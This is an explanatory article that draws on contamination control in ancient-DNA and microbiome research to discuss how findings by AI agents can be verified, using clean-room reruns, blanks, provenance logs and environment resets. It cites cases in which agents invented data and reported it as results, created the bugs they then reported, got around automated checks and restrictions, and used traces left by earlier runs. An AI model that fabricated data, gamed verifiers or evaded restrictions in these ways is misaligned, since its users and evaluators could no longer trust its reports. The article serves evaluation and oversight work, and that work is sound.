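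Cytosine, the base written as C, slowly turns into uracil, which the copying enzyme reads as T. This happens fastest where DNA is single-stranded, as it often is near a broken end. Old fragments therefore have many C-to-T changes at one end and, with the usual library preparation, matching G-to-A changes at the other, while fresh DNA has very few of either.

Researchers can use the damage to sort fragments. Suppose a bone yields 1,000 old fragments and 9,000 modern ones, and that 40% of the old fragments and 1% of the modern ones show this damage at an end. Keeping only the damaged fragments leaves 400 old and 90 modern ones, which raises the old share from 10% to 82% but discards 600 old fragments.

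Damage is evidence of DNA's age, but it doesn't identify whose DNA it is. *Cryptic Contamination and Phylogenetic Nonsense* cites evidence that contaminating DNA decays much as ancient DNA does, which makes the two hard to separate by damage alone. An AI agent doesn't have even this clue, because numbers in a file don't decay with age.

### Estimating how much is modern

Mitochondrial DNA provides a more direct measure of contamination. A person normally has a single mitochondrial sequence, so if a bone yields two, one of them probably came from somebody else. This works well for Neanderthals, whose mitochondrial DNA differs from that of all living people at several positions. For a later study, Green's group checked three extracts by reading just over 100 copies of a stretch containing such positions, and found that modern sequences made up 0–0.9%. But finding one modern copy in 110 is still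 compatible with a true contamination rate of about 5%.

The measure is harder to use on ancient members of our own species, because their sequences may differ from a contaminant's at only a few positions. Wall and Kim warned that it can also mislead about the rest of the genome. Suppose the old DNA has 2,000 mitochondrial copies for every copy of the chromosomes, while the contaminating DNA has 200. If 1% of the mitochondrial DNA is modern, the ratio of modern to old is 1 to 99. In the chromosomes the ratio is ten times higher, or 10 to 99, so about 9% of that DNA is modern.

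The X chromosome gives a separate estimate for males. A man has only one, so all of his fragments should have the same base at any given position. If some have a different base at a position where people are known to vary, they are either contamination or errors. Nearby positions where people rarely vary show how common errors are. The estimate is approximately:

contamination = (mismatches at variable positions − errors) / chance that a contaminating fragment differs

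Suppose 1.2% of fragments mismatch at the variable positions and 0.2% at the nearby ones, and a contaminating fragment has a 25% chance of differing from the man's own base. The estimated contamination is then (1.2% − 0.2%) / 25% = 4%. Dividing by 25% accounts for the three quarters of contaminating fragments that match the man's base, which this test can't detect.

The method doesn't work for females, whose two X chromosomes can differ without contamination. But a female bone shouldn't contain any Y chromosome, so Y fragments reveal contamination by a man. This check can't detect contamination by a woman. *Q&A: Who is H. sapiens really, and how do we know?* (2011) lists mitochondrial DNA, the Y chromosome and a statistical analysis of the other chromosomes as the three contamination checks on the 2010 Neanderthal genome. It concludes that contamination probably didn't explain the signs of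 interbreeding.

### A tag from the clean room

In the 2006 experiments, researchers took the Neanderthal extracts from a clean room to ordinary laboratories for processing and sequencing, where modern DNA could enter unnoticed. In their 2009 discussion of how to authenticate Neanderthal DNA, Green and colleagues relied on a precaution their group had since adopted, which was to attach a short artificial sequence, unique to the project, to the DNA fragments inside the clean room. The sequencing machine read this tag along with the fragment, and the researchers used only the sequences that had it.

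If a technician's skin cell falls into the tube after the researchers attach the tags, its DNA has no tag and the software discards it. But if an excavator left DNA on the bone decades earlier, those fragments get the same tag as the Neanderthal's. The tag shows only that a fragment was in the clean room during tagging. Similarly, a log that began after the agent had written lake_temps.csv would not show that the agent wrote the file.

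So researchers still need to estimate how much of the tagged DNA is modern, and to keep people from touching the bone. *From the field to the laboratory* (Llamas, Valverde and colleagues, 2017) therefore covers contamination from the excavation onwards.

### Samples with almost nothing in them

Researchers who look for bacteria in low-biomass samples, which contain few microbes, have the same problem. *Contamination in low microbial biomass microbiome studies* (Eisenhofer, Minich and colleagues, 2019), which Cooper helped to write, gives early recommendations for them. *Guidelines for preventing and reporting contamination in low-biomass microbiome studies* (Fierer, Leung and colleagues, 2025) gives the current ones.

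According to the supplement to the guidelines, a millilitre of material from the human colon contains about 100 billion microbial cells, while a gram of very dry Antarctic soil contains about 2,000. If the chemicals add DNA equivalent to 1,000 cells to each sample, contamination makes up about one part in 100 million of the DNA in the colon sample and a third of the DNA in the soil sample. A laboratory could therefore work on colon samples for years without noticing a contaminant that would ruin a study of the soil.

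*Blood microbiome signatures in systemic diseases* (2025) reports that blood, placenta and air samples often contain no more microbial DNA than blank controls do. *Impact of study design, contamination, and data characteristics on results and interpretation* (2025) reports that uncontrolled contamination has led people to question reported microbiomes in the placenta, the brain and tumours. Samples can also contaminate one another, which is especially harmful when a laboratory handles a sample with little DNA alongside one with much more.

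Fierer and colleagues recommend steps to reduce and identify contaminants at every stage, from collecting samples to reporting results. They also set minimum standards for reporting contamination and how it was removed. These standards partly answer Gilbert and colleagues' objection, because readers who know what the blanks contained, and not only that the researchers ran them, can judge the result. The guidelines are a consensus among 30 specialists, chosen after an informal search of the literature, so they rest more on expert judgement than on a measured comparison of methods.

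Later work has extended the advice. *Assessing contamination in DNA extraction kits commonly used for microbiome research* (2025) tests recent kits, because nobody had checked them lately, and recommends which to use for sparse samples. The *STREAMS guidelines* (2025) expand an earlier reporting checklist for human studies to cover microbes from the environment and other hosts.

Some fields still use contamination controls inconsistently. *Reproductive tract and follicular fluid microbiota and probiotic interventions in IVF/ICSI outcomes* (2026), a review of fertility research, looked for four precautions: reactions run without added DNA, extraction blanks, sterile sampling, and software to remove contaminants. Only five studies used all four. Their results matched the overall finding that women whose womb bacteria are mostly *Lactobacillus* tend to have better results from fertility treatment.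 This makes it less likely that contamination created the whole pattern, but five studies are too few to rule that out.

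## How can a finding be checked in an environment the agent has not touched?

Clean-room verification means repeating a check in an environment rebuilt from the original inputs, without any of the agent's traces except those it has declared as evidence. This is often possible with software and data, because anyone who has the original files can rebuild a project as it was before the agent started and test the agent's finding there.

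### The procedure

For the lake example, the check would go like this:

1. **Freeze the claim.** Write down the exact finding (warming of 0.3 °C per decade) and save the code that produced it. Nobody changes either after this point.
2. **Rebuild the environment.** Start a fresh machine with the same software and the files the user originally supplied.
3. **Admit only the declared evidence.** The agent lists every file the finding depends on and where each came from. The data get in only if the checker can obtain them again from the public server.
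4. **Rerun the check** in the clean copy.
5. **Compare** the result with the one from the agent's workspace.

The lake finding fails at step 3, because lake_temps.csv never came from the server. If the server is working again, the checker can download the real measurements and see whether the lake has warmed. Replaying all of the agent's commands on a fresh machine would not be enough, because the placeholder script would fill the file with similar numbers again and produce much the same trend.

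In *WebAnything* (2026), one agent builds working copies of websites and another checks them. Each copy is frozen during the check, so the checking agent can't repair what it is checking.

The rebuild has to cover more than the working folder. The cloud service used in *Scientific Agents* (2026) sometimes reused a container (an isolated software environment) and cleared only the working folder, so installed packages and temporary files stayed. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that installs software projects. The paper warns that cached packages and unrecorded commands from earlier repairs can make a broken setup look successful. The system accepts a setup only if the recorded steps also work in a clean container.

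The check also has to run where the agent can't affect it. Cuadron and Gupta found that the verifier certifying their benchmark environments had been running inside those environments. They dropped the 32 flagged environments and moved the verifier to a separate container, so that only the project's git folder passes from the agent to the verifier. In *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026), agents got around an experimental restriction while trying to do their assigned tasks. The experiment's statistically significant effect disappeared once the researchers enforced the restriction from outside the agents' control.

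The result from the new environment doesn't always have to match the agent's exactly. *MindForge* (2026) has agents build programs from source code, then repeats each build in a new sandbox. The rebuilt program doesn't have to be byte-for-byte identical to the agent's, as long as it passes the same behaviour checks.

### Adding a blank

One check is to run the same detector on an untouched copy of the environment that contains none of the agent's evidence, as a laboratory would test a blank sample. The detector is whatever produces the finding, such as a test, a script, or a program that judges whether an attack worked. It should find nothing in the copy. If it reports something, the signal comes from the detector or from the copy's normal behaviour, and the same signal in the agent's workspace is weak evidence for the finding.

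For a question about data, a blank is the same question without the data. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), Claude models answered 83% of the questions correctly without the data, and having it added only 12 percentage points. In ten tasks about genes, the researchers replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. Accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while accuracy with the data barely changed.

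The researchers also reversed the data to support a different answer. Agents followed the reversed data in 58% of runs when they could see the gene names and in 93% when they couldn't. So agents that recognised the genes often gave an answer they remembered, even when the data contradicted it.

### Four possible results

If the blank is silent, the checker can compare the agent's workspace with the clean copy.

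| The finding appears in | What this implies | What it doesn't imply |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies | It doesn't depend on the agent's undeclared changes | That it is true, since the original inputs or the detector may be faulty |
| Only the agent's workspace | Something the agent added or changed matters | That it is false, since the change may be legitimate setup |
| Only the clean copy | The agent's changes may be hiding a real effect | That the agent did anything wrong, since it may have fixed the problem |
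| Neither copy | Nothing now supports the finding as stated | That nothing is there, since some effects come and go |

When a finding appears only in the agent's workspace, the checker can look for the change responsible by adding the agent's changes to the clean copy in groups. If one of 64 changes is enough to produce the finding, testing half of the remaining candidates each time identifies it in six reruns. The checker can then judge whether that change was legitimate, like installing a library that the project's manual calls for, or illegitimate, like removing a password check.

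*CyberForge* (2026) uses the same comparison on purpose. An agent inserts a flaw into a program to create training material, and a verifier compares how the altered and clean versions respond to an attack. This lets the verifier attribute the result to the inserted flaw rather than to another failure.

### Most alarms can be false even if the test is good

Agents that search software for security flaws produce thousands of reports, which makes them a good case for studying clean-room checks. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW, a company that builds such agents, explained that so many reports are wrong because security flaws are rare. The talk uses the example of a disease that one person in 10,000 has. If a test for it is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, only about 1% of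 the people who test positive are sick.

Suppose that one in 1,000 candidate flaws is real. A test detects 99% of the real ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. For 100,000 candidates, the result is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real flaws | 99 | 1 |
| 99,900 false candidates | 999 | 98,901 |

Of the 1,098 flagged candidates, 99 (about 9%) are real. For 90% to be real, the test could flag only about one in every 9,000 false candidates.

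A scan for leaked answers can also pick up the agents' own traces. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) ran such a scan on the files and logs from seven tasks. The scan produced 348 hits, and a human reader found that none was a real leak. Some hits came from the phrase "ground truth", which agents had written about test cases they had made up. The scan was deliberately oversensitive, so a high count was expected.

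### Evidence that a model can't talk its way past

Dolan-Gavitt found that asking a language model whether a flaw is real gave very high false-positive rates. XBOW instead asked the agent for evidence that ordinary code could check. For many flaws, the code checked for a planted flag, a long random string hidden somewhere an attacker shouldn't be able to read. An agent that returns the string must have gained access, because guessing it is practically impossible.

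A planted flag also guards against mistaking data from the agent's own machine for data from the target. In an example from the talk, an agent tried to read a password file on the target, but a quoting mistake in its command made it read the one on its own machine instead. Every computer of that type has such a file, so the output looked like a break-in. The agent's own machine would not have contained the flag.

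Other kinds of flaws need different evidence. If an agent claims that it can run commands in a website's database, it must give the checker one request that makes the database wait one second and another that makes it wait five. The checker then sends both requests itself and measures the difference in response times.

Agents found ways around some of these checks. One check tested for a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. The software opened a web address supplied by the agent and looked for a pop-up message. One agent supplied an address that was itself code for showing the message, so the pop-up came from the address and not from the website. Trying the same address against a site known to be safe should have exposed the problem.

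With checks like these, XBOW's agents attacked thousands of software packages from a public library and reported 174 flaws to developers, with about 650 more waiting. Despite the talk's title, Dolan-Gavitt acknowledges that some false positives remain. Many applications for home storage devices, for example, let users read any file by design, so an agent can retrieve the flag without finding a flaw.

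### Agents that create the flaw they report

The internet company Cloudflare has seen agents make the mistake that clean-room verification is meant to catch. According to Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), an agent will edit the source code so that its attack works, then "triumphantly report the bug it just created." Cloudflare doesn't say how often this happens. It also doesn't say whether the agent still had a record of the edit when it wrote the report, so some of these cases may be closer to cheating than to forgetting.

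Cloudflare now requires each confirmed finding to include a test that demonstrates the flaw in the unmodified code. An ordinary program checks that the files named in the report exist, and a separate agent tries to disprove the finding. Of 20,799 candidates, about 12,057 (58%) passed this stage. The rest include duplicates and findings that needed manual reproduction, so the figures don't show how many flaws the agents had created.

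*Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to the code and circuits that check a computer's software when it starts. An agent has to demonstrate each flaw with a test, and a program compares the project's files before and after. The program downgrades the demonstration to "unverified" unless the agent ran at least one command and changed only test files. A model then rejects tests that replace the code being examined with a stand-in, or that would pass whether or not the flaw existed.

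One gap in the file comparison is that it counts build settings as test files, so an agent could switch off a security check there without being flagged. MacDonald and colleagues rely on the model's review to catch this, and they treat a successful test as evidence for the maintainers, not proof.

Cloudflare treats a finding without a working test as fake, while Mjolnir usually keeps it open as unverified. In two of the projects that MacDonald and colleagues examined, maintainers confirmed all 15 findings that had a successful test, but also three of the four that didn't. The test environments couldn't reproduce those three. Cloudflare's rule would have discarded them, though it may still suit a company with thousands of reports to review.

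Model reviewers can also discard real flaws before anyone tests them. When MacDonald and colleagues ran Mjolnir with Gemini 3.8 Flash on code with 34 known flaws, its agents found 18, but its reviewers wrongly dismissed eight of them. With the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, the reviewers dismissed two of the 19 flaws the agents found.

A finding can be false even when the agent tests it on an untouched copy of the code, if the agent sets up everything around that copy. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) had agents install about 25 web applications and attack those installations. The agents reported more than 200 flaws, each with a demonstration, but many were false positives. Some attacks worked only in a test environment, because the agents had overlooked settings or conditions that differ in real use. Bajaj and colleagues recommend test environments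 that mirror the real ones. They also repaired some of the flaws and repeated the attack on the repaired copy, which is a useful control because the attack should fail there.

### Data analysis

Agents have also reported made-up data as results in real research tasks. In a case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent was combining published studies of weight gain. Its web tool couldn't read one study's tables, which were images, and would not estimate the numbers. The agent filled in the missing averages in its own code, partly from an assumed baseline weight. It then reported a "significantly negative" effect with a p-value of 0.047. Some of its other inputs were genuine, and it labelled the invented ones a "reconstruction".

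Rerunning that code in a clean copy would give the same p-value. As in the lake example, the finding fails only when the checker asks for each input's source and there isn't one. Kuznetsov and colleagues enforce a similar rule for references. In one literature review by their agents, seven of the 21 cited identifiers appeared in none of the search results the agent had seen. Their software now compares each identifier with the sources the agent retrieved.

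A rerun reveals more when the agent wrote real analysis code but made up its output, as some agents did in *PRBench*. A checker who deletes the output files and runs the code will get different numbers or an error.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which about 80% of the inspected cases contained fabricated or invalidated experimental results. That figure includes results that were invalid for reasons other than fabrication, so the share of cases with fabricated data may be lower.

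Data leakage is harder to catch by rerunning the analysis. It occurs when a model learns from information it wouldn't have in real use, such as the answers to its own test. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites a survey that found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields, so people make this mistake too. According to *LeakBench* (2026), agents that build clinical risk models can reintroduce it with no human reviewing their work.

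One experiment in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) copies a fifth of the test cases, with their answers, into the training data. Suppose a model gets 70% of new cases right and remembers the answer to every copied one. Its measured accuracy is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%. Running the same pipeline in a clean environment repeats the leak, so it gives 76% again, still six points too high.

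To expose this error, the checker needs data the agent has never seen. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) tests agents that analyse particle-physics data. When an agent finishes its analysis program, the evaluators freeze the program and run it in isolation on simulated datasets. Each dataset has a different true value, which only the evaluators know. An analysis that contains the answer to one dataset will be wrong on the others.

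*A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) describes a similar check on a famous dataset, where a model might remember the published effect of $1,794. The researchers disguised the data and shifted the true effect by known amounts. The agent's estimates moved by about 80 cents for every dollar of shift and were almost never close to $1,794, so the agent was using the data.

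### When the clean copy is wrong

A true finding can fail in a clean copy of the environment because the copy lacks something the finding legitimately depends on. In the science-gateway study, 33 baseline trials reached a step where the agent had to build a container. All 33 builds failed because the evaluation machine lacked a feature the software needed, but someone who looked only at the results could have blamed the model.

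The checker has to let some setup into the new environment while keeping the finding itself out. The system in *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) extracts the setup steps from the agent's log and repeats them in order in a fresh container. The agent may adapt supporting test files but may not change any test's inputs or expected results. In *Beyond the Text* (2026), a system that reruns the experiments in agent-written papers is allowed to correct file paths and settings but not the method. These rules still require judgement, because a setting can also change a result.

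The clean copy can also differ from the real system in ways that make a false finding look true. In another project that MacDonald and colleagues examined, one reported flaw depended on a software stand-in for the hardware. Both maintainers rejected the report because the real hardware blocks that kind of access.

Rebuilding an environment from its original inputs also restores any contamination they contain. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can diagnose bugs, reports that the repositories supplied to agents included later changes, which an exact copy would also have contained. The benchmark's software flagged an attempt if its record contained an identifier that should have been hidden from the agent. For GPT-5.4, flagged attempts fell from 102 of 360 to four of 360 after the later changes were removed.

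### A second opinion from the same model

Repeating a check adds little if the second check makes the same mistakes. In the example with 100,000 candidates, if a second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, about 91% of the candidates that pass both tests are real, up from 9% after the first test. If the second test repeats half of the first test's false alarms and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the share is only 16%. If it repeats all of them, the share stays at about 9%.

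A new conversation makes a model less likely to overrate its own work, but it doesn't make the second check independent, because the same model can repeat its misreading. Cloudflare uses a different model for the later checks, which probably helps, though two models that learned from similar text can share a misconception.

Shared evidence causes the same problem even when the models differ. *A Design Space for Data Agents* (2026) examines ten entries in a data-analysis competition, six of which reused prepared evidence across several attempts at an answer. As with an agent's notes that all trace back to one file, agreement between such attempts doesn't show that the evidence is right. If the evidence is a table extracted from a document, extracting the table again would test it. The instructions for the checking model in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) apply the same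 principle by requiring it to work out the expected answer from the original specification, without calling the agent's code or repeating its reasoning.

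## What must a log record to show who made an artifact?

A clean-room check relies on a list of where each file came from. An agent that has lost its history can't reliably provide that list, but a log kept outside the agent can. For any file, table row or web page, the log should record which action of which run produced it, and from what inputs.

### What a transcript misses

A transcript contains the agent's commands and whatever they printed. If the agent runs a script, the transcript may not show the files the script wrote. Background processes can also keep changing files after the agent's last message.

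*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu et al., 2026) tested a chain of this kind. An agent ran a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and a monitoring program that the agent hadn't started later read the file. Langfuse, a tool for tracing AI applications, recorded the agent's own steps but didn't connect them to the later read. It can follow work across programs only if each program passes on an identifier. The paper's own system records events in the operating system instead, and reconstructed the chain in all 30 runs of each of its two versions on two types of computer. The researchers had designed the chain in advance, so the result doesn't show how much the system would miss in ordinary work.

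Undo features can have the same gap. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's checkpoints don't track files that shell commands modify. If a script created lake_temps.csv, the checkpoints wouldn't track it.

### A minimal record

Six fields are enough for most questions about origin.

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Content hash | Recognises the same content under another name |
| Location | Gives the file path, row number or web address |
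| Time | Puts versions in order |
| Run and process | Identifies the attempt, and the command or program within it |
| Inputs | Lists the hashes of what the action read |
| Origin | States whether the item was observed, derived or invented |

A hash is a short code that software computes from an item's content. Changing even one character changes the hash.

An item is observed if it came from outside, such as a download or a file from the user. It is derived if an action computed it from observed items, and invented if none of its content came from outside. Software can usually propose one of these labels from the inputs without asking the agent.

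In the lake example, the log might look like this:

| Time | Action | Read | Wrote | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Download measurements | Nothing (server down) | Nothing | |
| 10:05 | Write a script | Nothing | fill.py | Invented |
| 10:06 | Run fill.py | fill.py | lake_temps.csv | Invented |
| 14:40 | Run fit.py | fit.py, lake_temps.csv | trend.json | Invented |

Compaction happens between the third and fourth rows, but it doesn't affect the log. Before the agent reports a trend, the harness looks up trend.json and follows its inputs back to lake_temps.csv and then to fill.py. That history contains no measurements.

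*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel et al., 2026) describes a research assistant with a similar log. For each action, the software records the tool and its inputs, the time, the run, the model, and the files read and written, with their hashes. It also labels each link between an action and a file as observed, inferred, or reported only by the model. If someone regenerates a figure after the agent's notebook cites it, the software uses the hashes to flag the citation as stale.

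### A standard vocabulary

*PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the web standards body W3C, describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is an item such as a file, an activity is something that happens to entities, and an agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity. For example, lake_temps.csv is an entity that "was generated by" an activity, the running of fill.py. The AI agent is responsible for that activity and "acted on behalf of" the user.

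The standard distinguishes using an entity from deriving something from it. If a painter mixes a colour while working on a picture but never applies it, the picture isn't derived from that paint. Suppose fill.py had read a genuine list of the lake's measuring stations before making up their temperatures. An origin label based only on whether the inputs included outside data would wrongly mark the temperatures as "derived". A checker could still use the log to find fill.py and easily see the random-number generator there.

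In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extended the standard to AI agents. Their model adds tool runs and language model calls as activities, adds prompts and responses as entities, and links them all to the rest of the work. They applied it to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, where an AI agent chooses the settings for each layer using simulations and its earlier decisions. If a layer turns out badly, a researcher can trace the agent's decision back to its prompt and data, or forward to the layers it affected. The test was preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

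Souza and colleagues capture this information by adding code to each tool. *AgentTrails* (2026) instead reconstructs provenance afterwards from ordinary logs, which requires no changes to the tools but can't recover events that the logs missed. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) packages each run as a signed record that fits the W3C vocabulary. In tests on ten scenarios, it recorded every expected model call and tool call but captured, on average, only about 65% of the evidence streams declared for each scenario, because it doesn't yet record some types of event.

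Even a complete record doesn't show that a conclusion is justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced a decision from what supports it. The placeholder file influenced the lake report but doesn't support any claim about the lake. None of the benchmarks the paper catalogues tests the whole chain of provenance.

### Recording changes to files

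Brueckner and colleagues' software compares the workspace before and after each command, which is one way to catch a script's output. This can't show which files the command only read, or any file it created and then deleted. If two actions overlap, the comparison may also link a change to the wrong action, so the software marks such links as inferred. It scans up to 20,000 files per comparison and doesn't hash files larger than 512 MB, though it reports when it reaches these limits. The snapshots in Kiro, a coding tool, don't cover files outside the working directory.

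The other way is to record system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to read a file, write one or start another program. Cui and colleagues' system marks the agent's processes. The mark passes to every file they write, then to any process that reads those files. Recording these events slowed the test workloads by 0.2–3.5%.

This method can mark too much, because when a process ends, the system also marks its parent process, even if the parent never used the results. It can also miss things, since the marks disappear when the computer restarts, and it doesn't track network connections or files that a program maps directly into memory. A test complaint in a public bug tracker would therefore need a separate record, such as a log of the address of everything the posting tool submits.

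*AgentSight* (2025) combines system calls with the agent's traffic to the language model. This could connect a file to both the process that wrote it and the model response that led to it.

### Which lines did the agent write?

A file often contains code from both people and agents. Git can show which commit last changed a line, but as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out, it doesn't show whether a person or an AI made the change. The Agent Trace specification, proposed by the coding-tool company Cursor, lets tools label each contribution as human, AI, mixed or unknown.

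In *Tracybot*, Albu, Rosa and colleagues (2026) also record why an agent wrote a line. Their tool takes hidden git snapshots just before and after each agent edit, then links the changed lines to the request behind them. It also links them to the planning messages before that request, because the request may only be "go ahead".

A link like this might have helped the agent that broke its own earlier work in the Cleo library, because the agent could have followed it to the missing request. Albu and colleagues' tool shows the link to developers in their editor, so an agent would need its own way to read it.

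When a developer edits an agent's code, the tool compares the old and new versions and keeps crediting the agent if they are similar enough. That makes sense for formatting, but changing a time limit from 30 seconds to 300 is also a small edit, so the tool could credit the agent with a value the developer chose. In a survey based on screenshots, more than 83% of 24 participants agreed with the tool's attribution in four of five scenarios. Some found a choice between human and agent too simple for code that both had worked on.

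### Getting the record back to the agent

A log can prevent a false discovery only if its contents reach the agent or something that checks the agent's report.

| Place | When the agent sees it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| File name, such as placeholder_lake_temps.csv | When it lists or opens the file | Someone renames the file or saves the data under a new name |
| Header inside the file | When it reads the top of the file | A script copies only the columns of data |
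| Label in a memory note | When it retrieves the note | The label disappears when notes are merged |
| Lookup tool | When it asks | It doesn't think to ask |

Tests suggest that a label should state the conclusion directly. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave models five web pages that all repeated an invented claim and traced back to one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted guessing. GPT-4o-mini, an older, cheaper model, presented the claim as established in 96 of 100 cases. For 30 of the cases, the researchers gave it different amounts of help.

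| Information given to GPT-4o-mini | Claims presented as established |
|---|---|
| Which page cites which | 22 of 30 |
| Which pages are the original sources | 6 of 30 |
| Its own earlier analysis of the sources | 4 of 30 |
| A label giving the type of source | 0 of 30 |

Like a raw provenance log, the list of citations contains everything needed to reach the right answer. Stronger models make better use of it. When two sets of pages differed only in their citations, GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 clearly changed their answers, while the other nine models mostly didn't.

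The label also has to carry over from one context to the next. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised the weak source in 97 of 100 cases. But when it had to answer from its own summary, without the pages, it presented 76 of the 100 claims as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary reduced this to three. A fixed English sentence worked as well as a structured data field, so a harness could add "These are placeholder values, not measurements" to a compaction summary.

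Labels are only as reliable as the process that assigns them. Jiao and colleagues used a deliberately poor classifier to label the same weak sources for four models. The models presented the claim as established in 159 of the 164 cases where the label was wrong and in none of the 236 where it was right.

These labels did much better than the ones Chen and colleagues put on self-written records. Those labels helped reliably only when they correlated with the truth. One likely reason is that a model can't infer from "the agent wrote this" whether to believe the content.

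Even a clear warning doesn't cancel the influence of the text it covers. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models information that pointed to the wrong action, and varied only whether it was labelled "trusted" or "untrusted". Information labelled "untrusted" still reduced the models' support for the right action about half as much as information labelled "trusted". Changing the label changed the models' choice of action in 5.4% of these cases. Keeping placeholder data out of the final analysis, if the harness can do so, is safer than relying on a warning.

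A lookup tool avoids filling the agent's context with labels. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) tested agents that recorded what each stored verdict depended on and consulted that record later. They were nearly as safe as agents that checked everything, and made 37% fewer verification calls in the main test. But this worked only to the extent that the agents had recorded their reasons. An agent also has to realise that there is something to look up, so a harness could instead look up each file when the agent opens it and show the file's origin alongside its contents.

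### What a missing record means

The harness can keep a register of hashes of everything the agent has written and check each file against it before accepting the file as evidence. A forensic laboratory uses an elimination database of its staff's DNA in the same way. If a file matches, the checker should examine its inputs, though the file may still be accurate. The register matches only exact copies, so rounding the temperatures in a file to one decimal place would prevent a match. The new file can still be traced to the agent if the log includes the rounding step.

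A harness can tag each file when it creates it, much as ancient-DNA researchers tag DNA in a clean room. But a missing tag proves little, because bytes, unlike DNA, show no natural sign of age, and copying a file or running a simple command can change its recorded date. An untagged file could be real data, a trace from before logging began, or a copy that lost its tag.

Style can sometimes help identify which agent wrote a piece of code. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) trained a program to tell which of five agents had submitted a proposed code change, and the program scored 97.2% on a measure that accounts for both missed and false identifications. But the program used the agents' descriptions of their changes as well as the code, and *AgenTag* (2026) found that the code changes themselves added almost nothing to attribution.

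### Storage, privacy and control

A million hashes in the common SHA-256 format take up only 32 megabytes. Full copies of every file version take far more space, and a detailed graph of a long task can be slow to search. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a compromise in which the system keeps full provenance for high-risk actions and a summary for the rest. The danger is that an important action can look low-risk, as writing a temporary file for a test plot would have in the lake example. Search speed may be less of a problem, since Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system followed links up to five steps deep in a graph of 10 million links, and 99% of the searches took 46 milliseconds or less.

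Logs of commands and prompts can contain passwords and personal data. After its rules were fixed, the same system removed all 14 types of planted credentials and left nine harmless lookalikes intact. Albu and colleagues' tool keeps its snapshots on the developer's computer until a commit, then shares only the snapshots of committed files. Some people in their survey still worried that employers could use such records to monitor developers.

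The agent must not be able to change the log, or it could lose or rewrite the evidence. Brueckner and colleagues give their agent no tool for writing to its log. But an agent that can run shell commands may be able to edit any text file it can reach, so it's safer to keep the log under a separate account or on another machine. Signatures can expose later changes, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili's exposed all three kinds of tampering tested. They don't help if the record was already false when it was signed, so the agent shouldn't have access to the signing key either.

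## What does one run leave for the next, and how should environments be reset?

A log helps people trace a leftover file to its source. A reset removes leftovers before the next run begins, if they are on systems the evaluator controls. But agents that use the web also leave traces on other people's computers, which the evaluator can't reset.

### Search queries that became web pages

In March 2026, Anthropic reported a case of this involving BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that agents answer by searching the web. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the agent could search the live web and open pages, and the harness compacted its history at 50,000 tokens.

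Traces passed from one run to another like this:

1. An agent searched for a set of clues or a guess.
2. A shopping site automatically turned the query into a web page, with the agent's words in the page's address.
3. The page stayed online, where search engines could list it.
4. A later agent working on the same question searched for something similar and found the page.

Even pages that didn't contain the answer could affect later agents by showing how earlier agents had split up the question or what they had suspected. Agents with the same question tend to write similar queries, so they are likely to find one another's pages. Each round of testing can add more pages.

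At least one agent recognized that the pages it had found were traces of earlier runs. It wrote that "Multiple AI agents have previously searched for this same puzzle" and that the pages weren't real matches. We can't tell from this one case how often other agents mistook such traces for evidence.

If a shopping site had published the baseless "gold rush town" query from CompAct-Bench, a later agent could have found a page that seemed to connect the school in the question with a gold rush. In a log like the one for the lake example, the page would be labeled "observed" because it came from outside.

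*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) sorts the leaks that agents find on the live web into three kinds: material about the benchmark, the source text behind a question, and pages with both the question and its answer. The query pages differ in that agents create them just by taking the test, even if nobody publishes anything about the benchmark.

Evaluators can block a known leak and then check whether it mattered. When a review flagged 11 BrowseComp answers that a team of agents had reached in unintended ways, Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct. But Anthropic found that blocking individual web addresses wasn't enough, and a site that makes a new page for every query can produce addresses faster than anyone can list them.

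*When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) cites two more cases, both from cybersecurity testing. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that one agent left instructions and files that agents in later runs found and used. OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face described an agent that used public services and rebuilt its tools each time it moved to a new short-lived sandbox.

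### Leftovers inside the test environment

Traces can also pass between runs on the evaluator's own machines. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history from earlier trials of the same task.

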